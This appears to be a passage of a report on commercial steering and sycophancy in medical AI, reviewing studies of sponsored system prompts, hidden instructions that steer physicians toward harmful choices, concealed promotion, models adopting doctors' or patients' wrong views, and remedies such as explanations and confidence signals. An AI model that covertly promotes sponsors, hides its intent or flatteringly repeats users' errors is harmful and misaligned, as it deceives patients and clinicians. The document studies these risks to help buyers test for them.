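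A company that runs a chatbot can use the system prompt, the standing instructions that users normally do not see, to tell the model to favour a sponsor. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Ads in AI Chatbots?* that most of the 23 models they tested would recommend a sponsored flight costing about twice as much as the alternative.

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiment with ten freely downloadable models and two older OpenAI models. They also tried adding a short request to the user's message. The table gives the share of replies that recommended the sponsored flight.

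| Request added by the user | Ten downloadable models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

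The most successful request asked for the table mentioned in the title, but it also told the model to choose the cheapest flight. The sponsored flight was always the expensive one, so a model that followed that instruction would never recommend it. The request to disregard sponsorship is better evidence, because it did not mention price and still removed most of the effect. A clinician could try something similar, or ask for a table of each drug's benefits, harms and cost, but Maier and colleagues did not test these requests on medicines. Choosing the cheapest acceptable drug is also a poor rule when the drugs differ in ways that matter to the patient.

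In a separate test of a harmful product, the system prompt told the models to promote payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high interest, and the user described being in financial distress. The two OpenAI models promoted such loans in all 200 trials, and the other models did so in 958 of 1,000. Maier and colleagues conclude that user requests give no protection here, because a person in distress is in no position to compare offers. However, they did not try the requests in this test, so their conclusion rests on an argument about how people behave. The argument may also apply to a frightened patient whom a chatbot offers an unproven cancer treatment, but it applies less well to a doctor choosing between two blood-pressure drugs.

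The payday-loan result differs from the finding that adverts for inferior drugs had no clear effect. This is probably because Omar and colleagues showed the models an advert, whereas the payday-loan experiment instructed them to promote the product. The drug-advert result should therefore not reassure a hospital if a vendor can write sponsors into the system prompt.

### Whether people notice

Labelling sponsored suggestions, the obvious remedy, may do little to reduce their influence. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot. They randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. People chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time with search and 61.2% of the time with a chatbot that promoted them. Adding a "Sponsored" label did not significantly reduce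 the chatbot's influence. When the researchers told the model to conceal its intent, fewer than 10% of participants detected the promotion. The participants were not doctors, who might be more careful when choosing a drug, since that matters far more than choosing a free book.

An experiment on physicians suggests that expertise is not enough to protect against manipulation by AI. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) asked 225 physicians from 42 countries to make a series of decisions about anonymised patients in neurocritical care, the intensive care of people with brain injuries and similar conditions. Each physician worked with the same model under two sets of hidden instructions, one to steer the physician towards correct options and the other to steer them towards harmful ones.

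| | Model steering towards correct options | Model steering towards harmful options |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Physicians with at least one harmful decision | 21 | 190 |

More experienced physicians had no clear advantage. Of the 190 who made a harmful decision with the harmful version, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. Only two physicians said they suspected systematic steering or manipulation.

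These effects are larger than in most experiments with seeded errors, perhaps because the model could adapt its arguments to what the physician wrote. The study cannot confirm this, because it had no group that received the same wrong advice without the steering. It also had no unassisted group, so part of the gap between 2% and 49% may be the benefit of good advice. A vendor would be unlikely to steer doctors towards options that experts consider harmful, because someone would eventually notice. But the physicians in this study did not notice such steering, and a small push towards an acceptable drug made by a sponsor would be much harder to spot.

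### Checks a buyer can run

Users rarely notice steering, so the buyer has to look for it before they start using the tool. A sensible first step is to have the vendor state in writing who funds the tool, who selected the guidelines behind its recommendations, who decides when an alert appears, and whether adverts or sponsors' instructions ever enter the model's input. Honest answers about the guidelines and alerts would have exposed Practice Fusion's arrangement. A vendor could lie, but if its answers are in the contract, a false one gives the hospital grounds to act.

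The most direct test is to run the same cases with and without sponsorship, as the Mount Sinai researchers behind the drug-advert experiment recommend. The cases should have several acceptable treatments, since that is where adverts changed the choice. A hospital needs about 236 answers with sponsorship and 236 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 35% to 47.6%, by the usual formula for comparing two proportions. Running 30 cases eight times each way would provide enough answers, though more cases with fewer repetitions would be better. The hospital needs to check the results case by case as well as on average, because a tool could be neutral in 29 cases and always choose the sponsor's drug in the thirtieth.

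It helps to make the tool choose from a fixed list, because scoring free text with another language model is quick but unreliable. Maier and colleagues got a sponsored rate of 47% with one scoring model and 71% with another on the same 1,000 flight recommendations.

Some vendors will not provide a version without adverts. *Advertising in AI systems* (2025) proposes asking the same question repeatedly with different user profiles and locations to trigger different adverts. Recommendations that stay the same across profiles are more likely to reflect the medical question than those that vary. The method still needs an advert-free model, or a comparable filter, to separate the commercial parts from the rest.

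Neither comparison will reveal a preference that every version shares. *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots* (Wanjek, 2026) describes a study in *Nature Health* in which five leading models favoured familiar brands over products with the same active ingredient. Their choices often differed from what doctors prescribe and, in a simulation, substantially raised drug spending. Because all five favoured familiar brands, checking one model against another would not have exposed the preference. A hospital can instead compare the tool's choices with its own list of approved medicines and with its pharmacists' recommendations. Outsiders can also tamper with a tool's answers, for example by publishing large amounts of promotional text online for models to absorb.

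Another useful comparison is between patients who differ only in their finances. In the flight experiment, one OpenAI model recommended the sponsored ticket in 10% to 15% of trials when the user had $500 and in 88% to 93% when the user had $200,000. The size of the site's commission made almost no difference. A clinical tool might suggest more expensive drugs for well-insured patients, and a test using only one kind of patient would miss this.

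Testers should also run whole conversations, because a tool can steer decisions through the questions it asks. In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), a simulated shopping assistant asked questions before another model chose a product. The sponsored product was the best choice in 16 of 40 cases. The model chose it in 40% of cases after neutral questions and in 70% after questions designed to favour it. Simulated shoppers are weak evidence about real ones, but the pain alert worked similarly, starting with a question about pain rather than, say, a history of addiction.

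Finally, testers should inspect what happens after the software answers. Wójcik and colleagues point out that two chatbots can give identical advice while only one puts its owner's clinic one click away. A tester can count the clicks needed to order each recommended drug or book each service, and open the links to see where they lead. An imbalance may have a good explanation, such as which drugs the hospital pharmacy stocks, but the vendor should be able to give it.

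## How doctors, patients and language models sway one another

A language model with no sponsor can still give skewed advice, because its answers depend partly on what the user has already said. If a doctor mentions a suspected diagnosis, the model may repeat it as though it were an independent conclusion. If a patient insists on antibiotics, a chatbot may end up recommending them. Patients may also arrive at the clinic with a chatbot's advice about what the doctor should do.

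### Doctors' opinions in the model's answer

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured how far a doctor's reasoning changes a model's answer. They ran 61 cases from the New England Journal of Medicine on 21 variants of eight models. The variants differed mainly in how much reasoning the model did before answering. They gave each variant every case by itself, with an expert's list of possible diagnoses and next steps, and with a misleading version of that list. The misleading version left out the correct diagnosis and suggested steps that an inexperienced doctor might take. They instructed the models not to mimic the doctor.

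The models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often when they saw the expert's list, and all 21 variants improved. The misleading list lowered the rate by 5.4 points on average, and 14 variants did significantly worse. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's hardly changed. Seeing the expert's list also raised the share of runs in which the models' answers had at least three diagnoses in common with it, from 65.8% to 93.5%. For next steps, the share rose from 20.3% to 53.8%.

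The average gain from sharing the expert's list with the model is less useful to doctors than it looks. The list already contained the correct diagnosis, so a model could score by copying it, which would tell the doctor nothing new. The models also ranked the correct diagnosis first more often, which helps somewhat. But a doctor most needs a second opinion when the list omits the correct diagnosis, and sharing such a list made most models less likely to suggest it.

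The models also repeated some misleading steps that clinicians judged could kill the patient. On average, a model repeated 32.1% of these steps at least once in 20 runs of the same case, but only 5.3% in more than half of the runs. Running a case many times and keeping only the steps that recur in most runs would therefore remove most of the dangerous steps, while keeping about 73% of the expert's helpful ones. Adding a sentence in which the doctor admits to being unsure also helped the three models that Lopez and colleagues tried it on, although GPT-5 still repeated many of the most dangerous steps.

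Lopez and colleagues distinguish this copying from sycophancy. When a model is sycophantic, the doctor can see it agreeing and may discount its agreement. In these experiments, the models presented the doctor's ideas as their own independent analysis, so the doctor had no sign that the analysis should be discounted.

They also tested open disagreement by having a simulated doctor argue for the right diagnosis when the model had chosen a wrong one, and for a plausible wrong diagnosis when the model had chosen the right one.

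| | Switched to the right diagnosis | Switched to the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% |

GPT-4o accepted almost any argument, so a doctor could learn almost nothing from its agreement. GPT-5 with reasoning resisted bad arguments but also rejected most good ones. It is probably still the better choice for a second opinion, because a doctor can overrule it.

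Models can also defer more to clinicians who appear more senior. In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave three models 308 multiple-choice questions, each with an answer attributed to a clinician. When GPT-4o's own answer differed, it switched to the clinician's answer 2.0% of the time if the clinician was described as a medical student and 12.8% if described as a specialist. For Claude Sonnet 5, a much newer model, the figures were 3.5% and 14.4%. Some deference to specialists is sensible, since they are more often right. But both models were less accurate when given a correct answer from a medical student than when given no advice.

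Arguments swayed GPT-4o far more than a doctor's rank did. The researchers had the model write a plausible argument for each wrong answer, then presented these arguments to it as a doctor's view. It abandoned a correct answer 31.2% of the time, compared with 1.2% when the doctor gave a wrong answer without an argument. Sound arguments led it to correct 93.5% of its wrong answers, so making a model harder to persuade would also prevent some useful corrections.

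Zhu and colleagues repeated the same objection to GPT-4o ten times. When they simply disagreed, the model dropped a correct answer at least once in 22.7% of cases, though it often returned to the correct one. Naming a particular wrong answer changed fewer cases (16.0%), but those changes tended to last. Claiming to be a senior physician changed only 8.3% of answers. The first change typically came after four to six rounds, so a test that challenges the model only once will underestimate the problem.

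Pressure may account for only a small part of the harmful advice that models give. *LLMs Can Do Medical Harm* analysed about ten million responses from 20 models to cases with a safety or ethical dilemma. Models gave harmful responses most often when someone in authority told them what to do or offered to take responsibility. Without a safety reminder, 16.6% of all responses were potentially harmful, compared with 14.3% to 16.0% of responses to neutral prompts. A short reminder to verify or escalate unsafe requests cut the overall rate to 10.1%, a larger difference than the one between prompts with and without pressure.

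### A second opinion that repeats the first

Suppose a 52-year-old man with a tear in the wall of his aorta comes to an emergency department with sudden, severe chest pain that spreads to his back. The doctor types a summary, adds "I think this is a heart attack" and asks whether the model agrees. The model agrees and lists the features that fit. The doctor takes this as a second opinion in favour of a heart attack and gives the man drugs that prevent clotting, which could make him bleed to death.

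Rosenbacke and colleagues call it a false confirmation error when the doctor and the AI agree and both are wrong, according to *Reply to*, a response by other researchers. This can happen by coincidence when the two opinions are independent, but it happens much more often when one has shaped the other.

Invented but plausible numbers can illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose the doctor's first diagnosis is right for 700 of 1,000 such patients. A model that hasn't been told the diagnosis gives the same one in 80% of the cases where the doctor is right and 10% of those where the doctor is wrong. If the model is told the diagnosis first, it agrees in 95% of the cases where the doctor is right and 60% of those where the doctor is wrong. The last row uses GPT-4o's figures from the argument experiment, 100% and 97%, to roughly approximate an extremely agreeable model.

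| | Agrees, doctor right | Agrees, doctor wrong | Chance the doctor is right, given agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model has not heard the diagnosis | 560 | 30 | 95% |
| Model has heard it | 665 | 180 | 79% |
| Extremely agreeable model | 700 | 291 | 71% |

The doctor was 70% likely to be right before asking. If the model agrees independently, the doctor can raise that to 95%, but agreement from the extremely agreeable model justifies almost no change. If the doctor treats all agreement as independent, 180 or 291 patients, depending on the model, have a wrong diagnosis that looks almost certain, instead of 30. Disagreement is more informative when it comes from a model that tends to agree. When the model in the middle row has heard the diagnosis and disagrees, the doctor is wrong 77% of the time, compared with 66% when a model that has not heard it disagrees.

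Doctors rarely reconsider a diagnosis when an AI agrees with it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists’ Accuracy*, an experiment on images of possible skin cancer, dermatologists gave a diagnosis and then saw the result from an image classifier, which had no access to their diagnosis. When both were wrong, the dermatologists kept their diagnosis 99% of the time. When they were wrong and the classifier was right, they switched 46% of the time. Independent agreement is a good reason to keep a diagnosis, but a chatbot's agreement is not if it only repeats the doctor's opinion.

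For models that tend to agree with the user, Lopez and colleagues recommend asking for the model's opinion before giving one's own. A doctor can still write down a diagnosis first, as long as it stays out of the prompt. Withholding opinions is harder when the tool reads the patient's record, which already contains those of the care team. In *Using secure artificial intelligence agents integrated within the electronic medical record*, a pilot study in Northern California, AI agents judged whether doctors had been right to order blood cultures. The agents tended to agree with the care team even when the prompt was neutral, and the word "sepsis" in the notes influenced their judgement. The care team may often have been right, so agreement alone does not prove that the notes swayed the agents. But a hospital that wants an independent check would have to remove the team's conclusions from what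 the tool reads.

### Patients who insist

Under pressure from patients, doctors sometimes prescribe antibiotics or order scans that they know will not help. *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models do the same. One model played an emergency patient who wanted an opioid for ordinary back pain, an antibiotic for viral sinusitis or a CT scan for a migraine. Nineteen models each played the doctor. Their prompts included the relevant guideline, which advised against the request, and an instruction to be empathetic. The patient pressed for ten exchanges, using one of five tactics, such as expressing fear or citing a supposed study.

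Across 1,425 encounters, the models agreed to the request about 36% of the time. Individual models ranged from 0% to 100%.

| | Opioid | Antibiotic | CT scan | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 0% | 52% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12% | 60% | 68% | 47% |
| GPT-5 mini | 56% | 32% | 52% | 47% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
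| All 19 models | 27% | 38% | 44% | 36% |

The model used mattered far more than the patient's tactic, as all five tactics succeeded at nearly the same rate, between 35% and 39%. Newer models were not consistently better, and two models with the same overall rate could fail on different requests. Peng and colleagues suggest that models refuse opioids more readily because the harm is vivid, whereas an unnecessary scan harms slowly, through radiation, cost and chance findings that lead to further tests. GPT-5's results fit that explanation well, but GPT-5 mini refused unnecessary scans more readily than opioids.

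The scoring is credible, since three models judged each conversation and their majority verdict almost always matched those of two physicians who checked a sample of 95. The 36% is harder to interpret because no human doctors faced the same simulated patient. Each model also had only 75 encounters, so one that scored zero could still have a true rate of nearly 5%. And the models acted alone, whereas a doctor can, at least in principle, reject the advice of an AI tool.

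These models date from October 2025 or earlier. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) found that larger models resisted pressure much better than small ones, but even the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 occasionally gave in. In *MedPRESS*, Joy and Farhan (2026) tested 20 models in 600 five-turn conversations with insistent patients. Instructions against sycophancy made several models safer but did not eliminate unsafe agreement.

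A patient's objections can change a model's diagnosis even when the model doesn't adopt the patient's opinion, so counting only adoptions can understate the patient's influence. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), simulated patients insisted on a wrong diagnosis for three turns. On average, the models adopted it 23.2% of the time, and 32.1% when it was close to the correct one. GPT-5.6 Luna adopted a close wrong diagnosis in only 15.7% of conversations but changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5%, mostly to a third diagnosis that neither side had proposed at the start. Some of these changes may have been improvements, but a diagnosis that shifts so often when a patient objects is a poor basis for treatment.

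Part of the cause may be training that rewards models for pleasing people. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* compares ordinary models with versions trained to be warmer, using questions asked with and without a user's wrong belief attached. Asking both ways separates errors caused by the belief from errors the model would have made anyway, and a hospital could use the same method on its own cases. But warmth need not lead a model to give in. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-3 mini refused every request in the emergency encounters despite being instructed to be empathetic, although nobody measured how warm their refusals were.

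Having one model talk to the patient and another make the diagnosis may help more than changing a model's instructions. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, simulated patients who were convinced of a wrong self-diagnosis and stressed whatever supported it. The accuracy of six older models fell by 7 to 39 percentage points, and changing their instructions helped little. When a separate reasoning model read the finished conversation and made the diagnosis, accuracy rose by about 10 to 39 points for most of them, so many of the conversations must have contained the facts needed for the right answer. But the reasoning model was also more capable than some of the models it replaced, so the separation accounts for only part of the improvement.

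### Chatbots that patients consult before a visit

Patients have little basis for judging a chatbot's answer. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), members of the public rated inaccurate AI answers about as trustworthy as doctors' answers. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study of nearly 800 people using an AI tool for skin conditions. Fluent explanations made laypeople more likely to trust the tool whether it was right or wrong. The effect was much weaker, but still present, in people with clinical training.

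The best evidence on what happens when such patients then see a doctor comes from a trial at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China. Chen, Li and colleagues (*Directional AI Advice*, 2026) randomly offered a chatbot to half of the adults who booked appointments online with 117 physicians in June 2025. Patients could use it to describe their symptoms and ask questions before the visit. The analysis covered 11,666 visits to these physicians and 6,010 visits to other physicians whose patients had no access to the chatbot.

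When the chatbot mentioned antibiotics, it added a warning 87.6% of the time, and when it mentioned traditional Chinese medicine, it did so 90.8% of the time. When it mentioned diagnostic tests, it recommended them without caution 94.5% of the time. It usually raised these subjects itself. Patients mentioned medicines in 11.4% of their messages, while the chatbot mentioned them in 58.9% of its replies.

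What doctors did shifted the same way.

| | No access to the chatbot | Access to the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Received a prescription | 88.8% | 84.3% |
| Had a diagnostic test | about 22% | 24.7% |
| Very satisfied with the visit | about 86% | 83.3% |
| Intended to follow the doctor's advice fully | 90% | 84.5% |

Only 17% of the patients with access used the chatbot. Assuming the offer affected only those who used it, using the chatbot cut the chance of a prescription by about 27 percentage points and raised the chance of a test by 16. These effects are large for one short conversation. They were concentrated among physicians who said they welcomed what patients had learned elsewhere, which suggests that the patients' questions and requests caused them. Physicians did not change how they treated patients without access, and total spending did not change significantly.

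The figures on satisfaction and intentions are weaker evidence, because only 13% of patients answered the survey, and those with access to the chatbot were less likely to answer. Patients with access bought their prescribed medicines and completed their tests about as often as those without it. Physicians who saw patients with access were somewhat more likely to say that their patients described symptoms clearly, but also reported that patients followed advice less well. Patients and physicians therefore disagreed about whether the chatbot had improved the conversation.

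Chen and colleagues attribute the chatbot's lean to caution that developers build in to protect themselves. A developer may be sued if its model recommends a drug that harms someone, whereas patients and insurers pay for unnecessary tests. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm as one aim. The researchers also sent the patients' opening messages to six other models. When these models mentioned a test, they recommended it without caution 92% to 99% of the time, but for medicines the share ranged from 10% to 56%. Chen and colleagues argue that the share for medicines would not vary so much between models if it simply reflected the medical evidence.

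The variation shows that design matters, but it doesn't show that fear of lawsuits is the reason. A chatbot cannot examine anyone, and two-thirds of the patients' messages described symptoms and asked what was causing them. A careful doctor answering by telephone might also suggest a test and warn against taking antibiotics without seeing a doctor first. The trial also didn't include a chatbot with a different lean, so some of the fall in prescribing may have occurred because patients were better prepared and asked for fewer drugs.

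Whether patients benefited is also unclear. Chinese hospitals are known to overprescribe antibiotics, so fewer prescriptions may be an improvement, but some patients may have gone without a drug they needed. Patients with access were slightly less likely to return within two weeks, but this could easily be due to chance or to patients feeling less need to come back.

### Honest advice with side effects, or manipulation

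Most of what the Sichuan chatbot did looks like honest advice. A warning about an antibiotic's side effects is relevant to deciding whether to take it, and the patient can raise it with the doctor. The warning is not manipulative just because it leads to fewer prescriptions.

The selection of warnings is harder to defend. Tests can also cause harm, including false alarms and radiation exposure, but the chatbot mentioned a caution in only 3.3% of the cases where it discussed tests. If a developer left out these cautions because patients rarely sue over unnecessary scans, the developer's interests shaped what the patient received as medical advice. A farmer in Sichuan is unlikely to learn of that aim from a long document written for developers. If the omission was an unplanned result of training, it is better described as a bias.

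It is unlikely that anyone tuned the Sichuan hospital's chatbot to sell tests, because the six general-purpose models recommended them just as freely. A commercial motive was fair to suspect, since the hospital's revenue depends on how many services it provides.

Unintended sycophancy is closer to error than to manipulation. But a company that knows its model endorses dangerous requests, and leaves it that way because agreeable chatbots keep users, is exploiting people's liking for agreement. People can also manipulate models by giving them fabricated arguments, as when a patient invents a study to get an opioid from a chatbot.

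### When an AI contradicts the doctor

A doctor who rejects an AI's advice may have to explain this to the patient. In *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher asked 1,606 US adults to imagine that a lung scan had found a small nodule. Some read a report from a radiologist alone, and others read one in which an AI and a radiologist agreed or disagreed.

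When the radiologist advised waiting six months and the AI advised another scan immediately, 47.9% of participants chose to follow the radiologist, compared with 63.0% when there was no AI. They also rated the radiologist lower, at 6.8 out of 10 instead of 7.5. There was no such drop when the radiologist advised more testing than the AI.

This gives doctors a reason to order tests that they think unnecessary. Chatbots already tend to recommend tests, so patients' own chatbots and the hospital's tools could both encourage more testing. The participants' reaction was understandable, though. The AI had put the risk of cancer at 5% to 15% and the radiologist at 1% to 2%, and many people would want another scan if a second human radiologist had given the higher figure. The experiment did not include that comparison, so it does not show that an AI undermines a doctor more than a colleague would.

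In *When AI Disagrees*, an experiment by Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), 135 people had a stress-management session with a chatbot playing a doctor, which then offered to consult an AI assistant. When the assistant disagreed with the doctor, participants saw more medical uncertainty and trusted the doctor less. When it agreed, they found the recommendation more credible but the doctor lazier. Penn State's press release, *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors*, instead links perceived laziness to disagreement, which contradicts the paper's abstract. The experiment was small and used a simulated doctor, so it is weak evidence about real doctors.

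Just learning that a doctor uses AI may make people trust the doctor somewhat less. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a doctor's trustworthiness at 3.88 points when the description did not mention AI and 3.62 when it said the doctor used AI for diagnosis. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* cites other experiments that found no difference.

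Patients who consult a chatbot themselves seem reassured when it agrees with their doctor. Most participants in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* said that AI had maintained or strengthened their trust in doctors, often because both were "pointing in the same direction". But like the doctor who typed in "heart attack", a patient who tells the chatbot what the doctor said and then asks whether it is right may get a false confirmation.

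The Penn State researchers suggest that doctors explain why the AI might be wrong, for example because its data came mostly from patients unlike this one, which is useful if true. They also suggest a softer approach, saying only that a tool has highlighted some points worth exploring. This may keep the patient calm, but if the AI has recommended a different treatment, the patient would not know to ask about the disagreement.

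## Training, screen design and workflow that reduce over-reliance

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that people do not always review AI output effectively and consistently. Hospitals and developers can try to improve this review by training clinicians or by changing what the screen shows or when the advice appears.

Any such remedy should be tested with both wrong and correct advice, because a doctor who learns to reject all advice will also follow fewer errors. In the break-even formula, the remedy should raise b, clinicians' accuracy after wrong advice, without lowering a, their accuracy after correct advice.

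### Training

Training is the easiest remedy to adopt because hospitals can introduce it without changing the software, but the evidence for it is thin. Qazi's trial had no untrained group, so it could not show whether the 20-hour course helped its doctors. Cusacovich and colleagues cite recent work suggesting that doctors benefit more from language models after training in AI. However, doctors' overall results can improve simply because they trust a good tool more, so this benefit does not show that training reduces over-reliance.

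Telling people that a tool makes mistakes does little to reduce over-reliance, as the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues showed. Knowledge of the medical task may protect better than knowledge of AI. The radiology residents who resisted wrong risk estimates had all completed a breast-imaging rotation, though they were also more senior. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong output more often. A course could therefore focus on cases that the hospital's own tool got wrong and immediately show doctors what they missed.

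A 20-hour course for 200 doctors takes 4,000 hours, more than two years of full-time work for one doctor. Few hospitals can train everyone at once, so a hospital can choose at random who goes first, then test both groups on cases that include deliberately wrong AI outputs before the second group starts the course. The course has failed if the trained doctors follow as many wrong outputs as the untrained ones, or if they follow fewer only because they reject more of the AI's advice overall, including good advice.

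One objection to training is that it puts the burden in the wrong place. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025) reports that Myers and co-authors think physicians carry a disproportionate moral responsibility when they must work out alone how far to trust AI. They want healthcare organisations to take on more of this work. For example, a hospital can tell its doctors which kinds of patients the tool did badly on in local tests, something no doctor could learn from one patient at a time.

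### Explanations of the output

An explanation is meant to let a doctor check the grounds for an AI recommendation as well as the recommendation itself. By 2023 regulators were recommending explanations to protect against model errors, although nobody had established that they worked. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether they did with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states.

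The clinicians read vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They saw two vignettes without AI and six with it. A standard model made the predictions for three of the six, and a model that the researchers had deliberately biased made them for the other three. Half of the clinicians also saw an explanation, an image showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%.

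| Change in accuracy from 73.0% | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Explanations recovered only 2.3 points of the loss from the biased model, and the confidence interval (−2.7 to 7.2) includes zero. The clinicians had a fair chance of spotting the problem, because the images openly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. But they still had to realise that bone density has nothing to do with pneumonia and distrust the prediction for that reason.

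On these figures, an AI without explanations would make clinicians less accurate overall if its predictions were biased in more than about a fifth of cases. With explanations, the threshold would be about a third, but the difference could be due to chance.

Later imaging studies have not shown that explanations help clinicians catch an AI's errors. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw an image explaining it. The gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. Some of those eight measured how much people understood or trusted the explanations rather than how many errors they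 caught, even though a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer would score well on trust.

Language models can explain their answers in words, which ought to be easier to check than a coloured patch on a scan. In the most informative test so far, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work without AI or with GPT-4's output in one of three formats. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a short text and at least one image.

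| Format | GPT-4 correct | Radiologists who followed a wrong diagnosis | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 25–31% | +5.0 points |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | 65% (first on list) | 63–80% | +2.5 points |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30% | +12.2 points |

Only the gain with step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant, and the table gives little support for the researchers' conclusion that reasoning helps physicians spot errors. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw almost no explanation. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, which could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points separating the two groups. The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for GPT-4's correctness, but it was not significant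 in the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, which also had the least room for a difference to appear.

Radiologists followed the ranked list's first entry at least twice as often when it was wrong, even though a list looks like the safer design because doctors are taught to consider several diagnoses. The researchers suggest that five named options make the possibilities seem complete, so people stop looking for others. A hospital that prefers lists should test them with cases whose correct diagnosis is missing from the list.

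Explanations also take time to read. The step-by-step version averaged 189 words, compared with 63 for the diagnosis alone. A written explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer, in which case checking the explanation does not verify the answer. Explanations are failing if they make doctors accept both right and wrong advice more often, as supporting citations did in the experiment described earlier.

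### Warning lights

A confidence signal shows how likely the AI's advice is to be right, so doctors can save their checking for the cases that need it. It works only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the advice marked "80%" is correct.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested such a signal in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the follow-up to Qazi's first trial. The 72 physicians, all with AI training, worked through six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw how accurate ChatGPT is on standard medical tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. This second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence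 interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The average gain covers all six vignettes, so if it came entirely from the three with errors, the gain on those was about 15 points. The result is among the best for any remedy against over-reliance on a language model, although the interval also includes a very small benefit. The physicians who saw the traffic light always saw the general accuracy figure too, so the trial cannot separate the effects of the two. A hospital that installs only the light, or only a line of text about accuracy, might not get the same result.

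The light's colour was based on the average confidence rating from three language models, listed in the trial's registration as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. One of the planned raters was therefore essentially the same model that gave the advice. The light was to turn red if the average confidence fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but under 100%, and green only at 100%. A single low rating can be enough to turn the light red. For example, if the usual accuracy is 85%, two ratings of 100% and one of 40% give an average of 80%, which is below the threshold.

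The design fails when all three models make the same mistake, which can easily happen because developers train models on much of the same text. If a guideline has changed and most of the text online still describes the old version, all three models may approve an outdated dose. The doctor then sees a green light next to the wrong advice, which may be worse than seeing no light at all.

To estimate roughly how much this matters, suppose that each model on its own misses 20% of 1,000 wrong recommendations. Suppose also that doctors follow 50% of wrong advice when there is no light, 20% when the light shows a warning and 80% when it is green.

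| Overlap between the models' mistakes | Wrong advice with a green light | Wrong advice that doctors follow |
|---|---|---|
| No light | – | 500 |
| None (independent mistakes) | 8 | 205 |
| Half of each model's misses have a shared cause | 101 | 261 |
| Complete | 200 | 320 |

Even with complete overlap, the light reduces the number of errors followed in this example. It would increase that number only if more than half of all wrong advice got a green light. But with complete overlap, half of the 320 remaining errors carry a green light, and neither the doctor nor a later reviewer has any particular reason to look at them again.

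The trial probably overstates how well the light catches errors, because the researchers wrote the errors into ChatGPT's recommendations and these were not mistakes the models were inclined to make. When ChatGPT-5.1 makes a real error, GPT-5.1 may well repeat it as a rater. A buyer can check this cheaply by running the tool's real past errors through the raters and counting how many get a green light. Using raters from other developers helps, as does adding a check that isn't a language model, such as a drug-interaction database.

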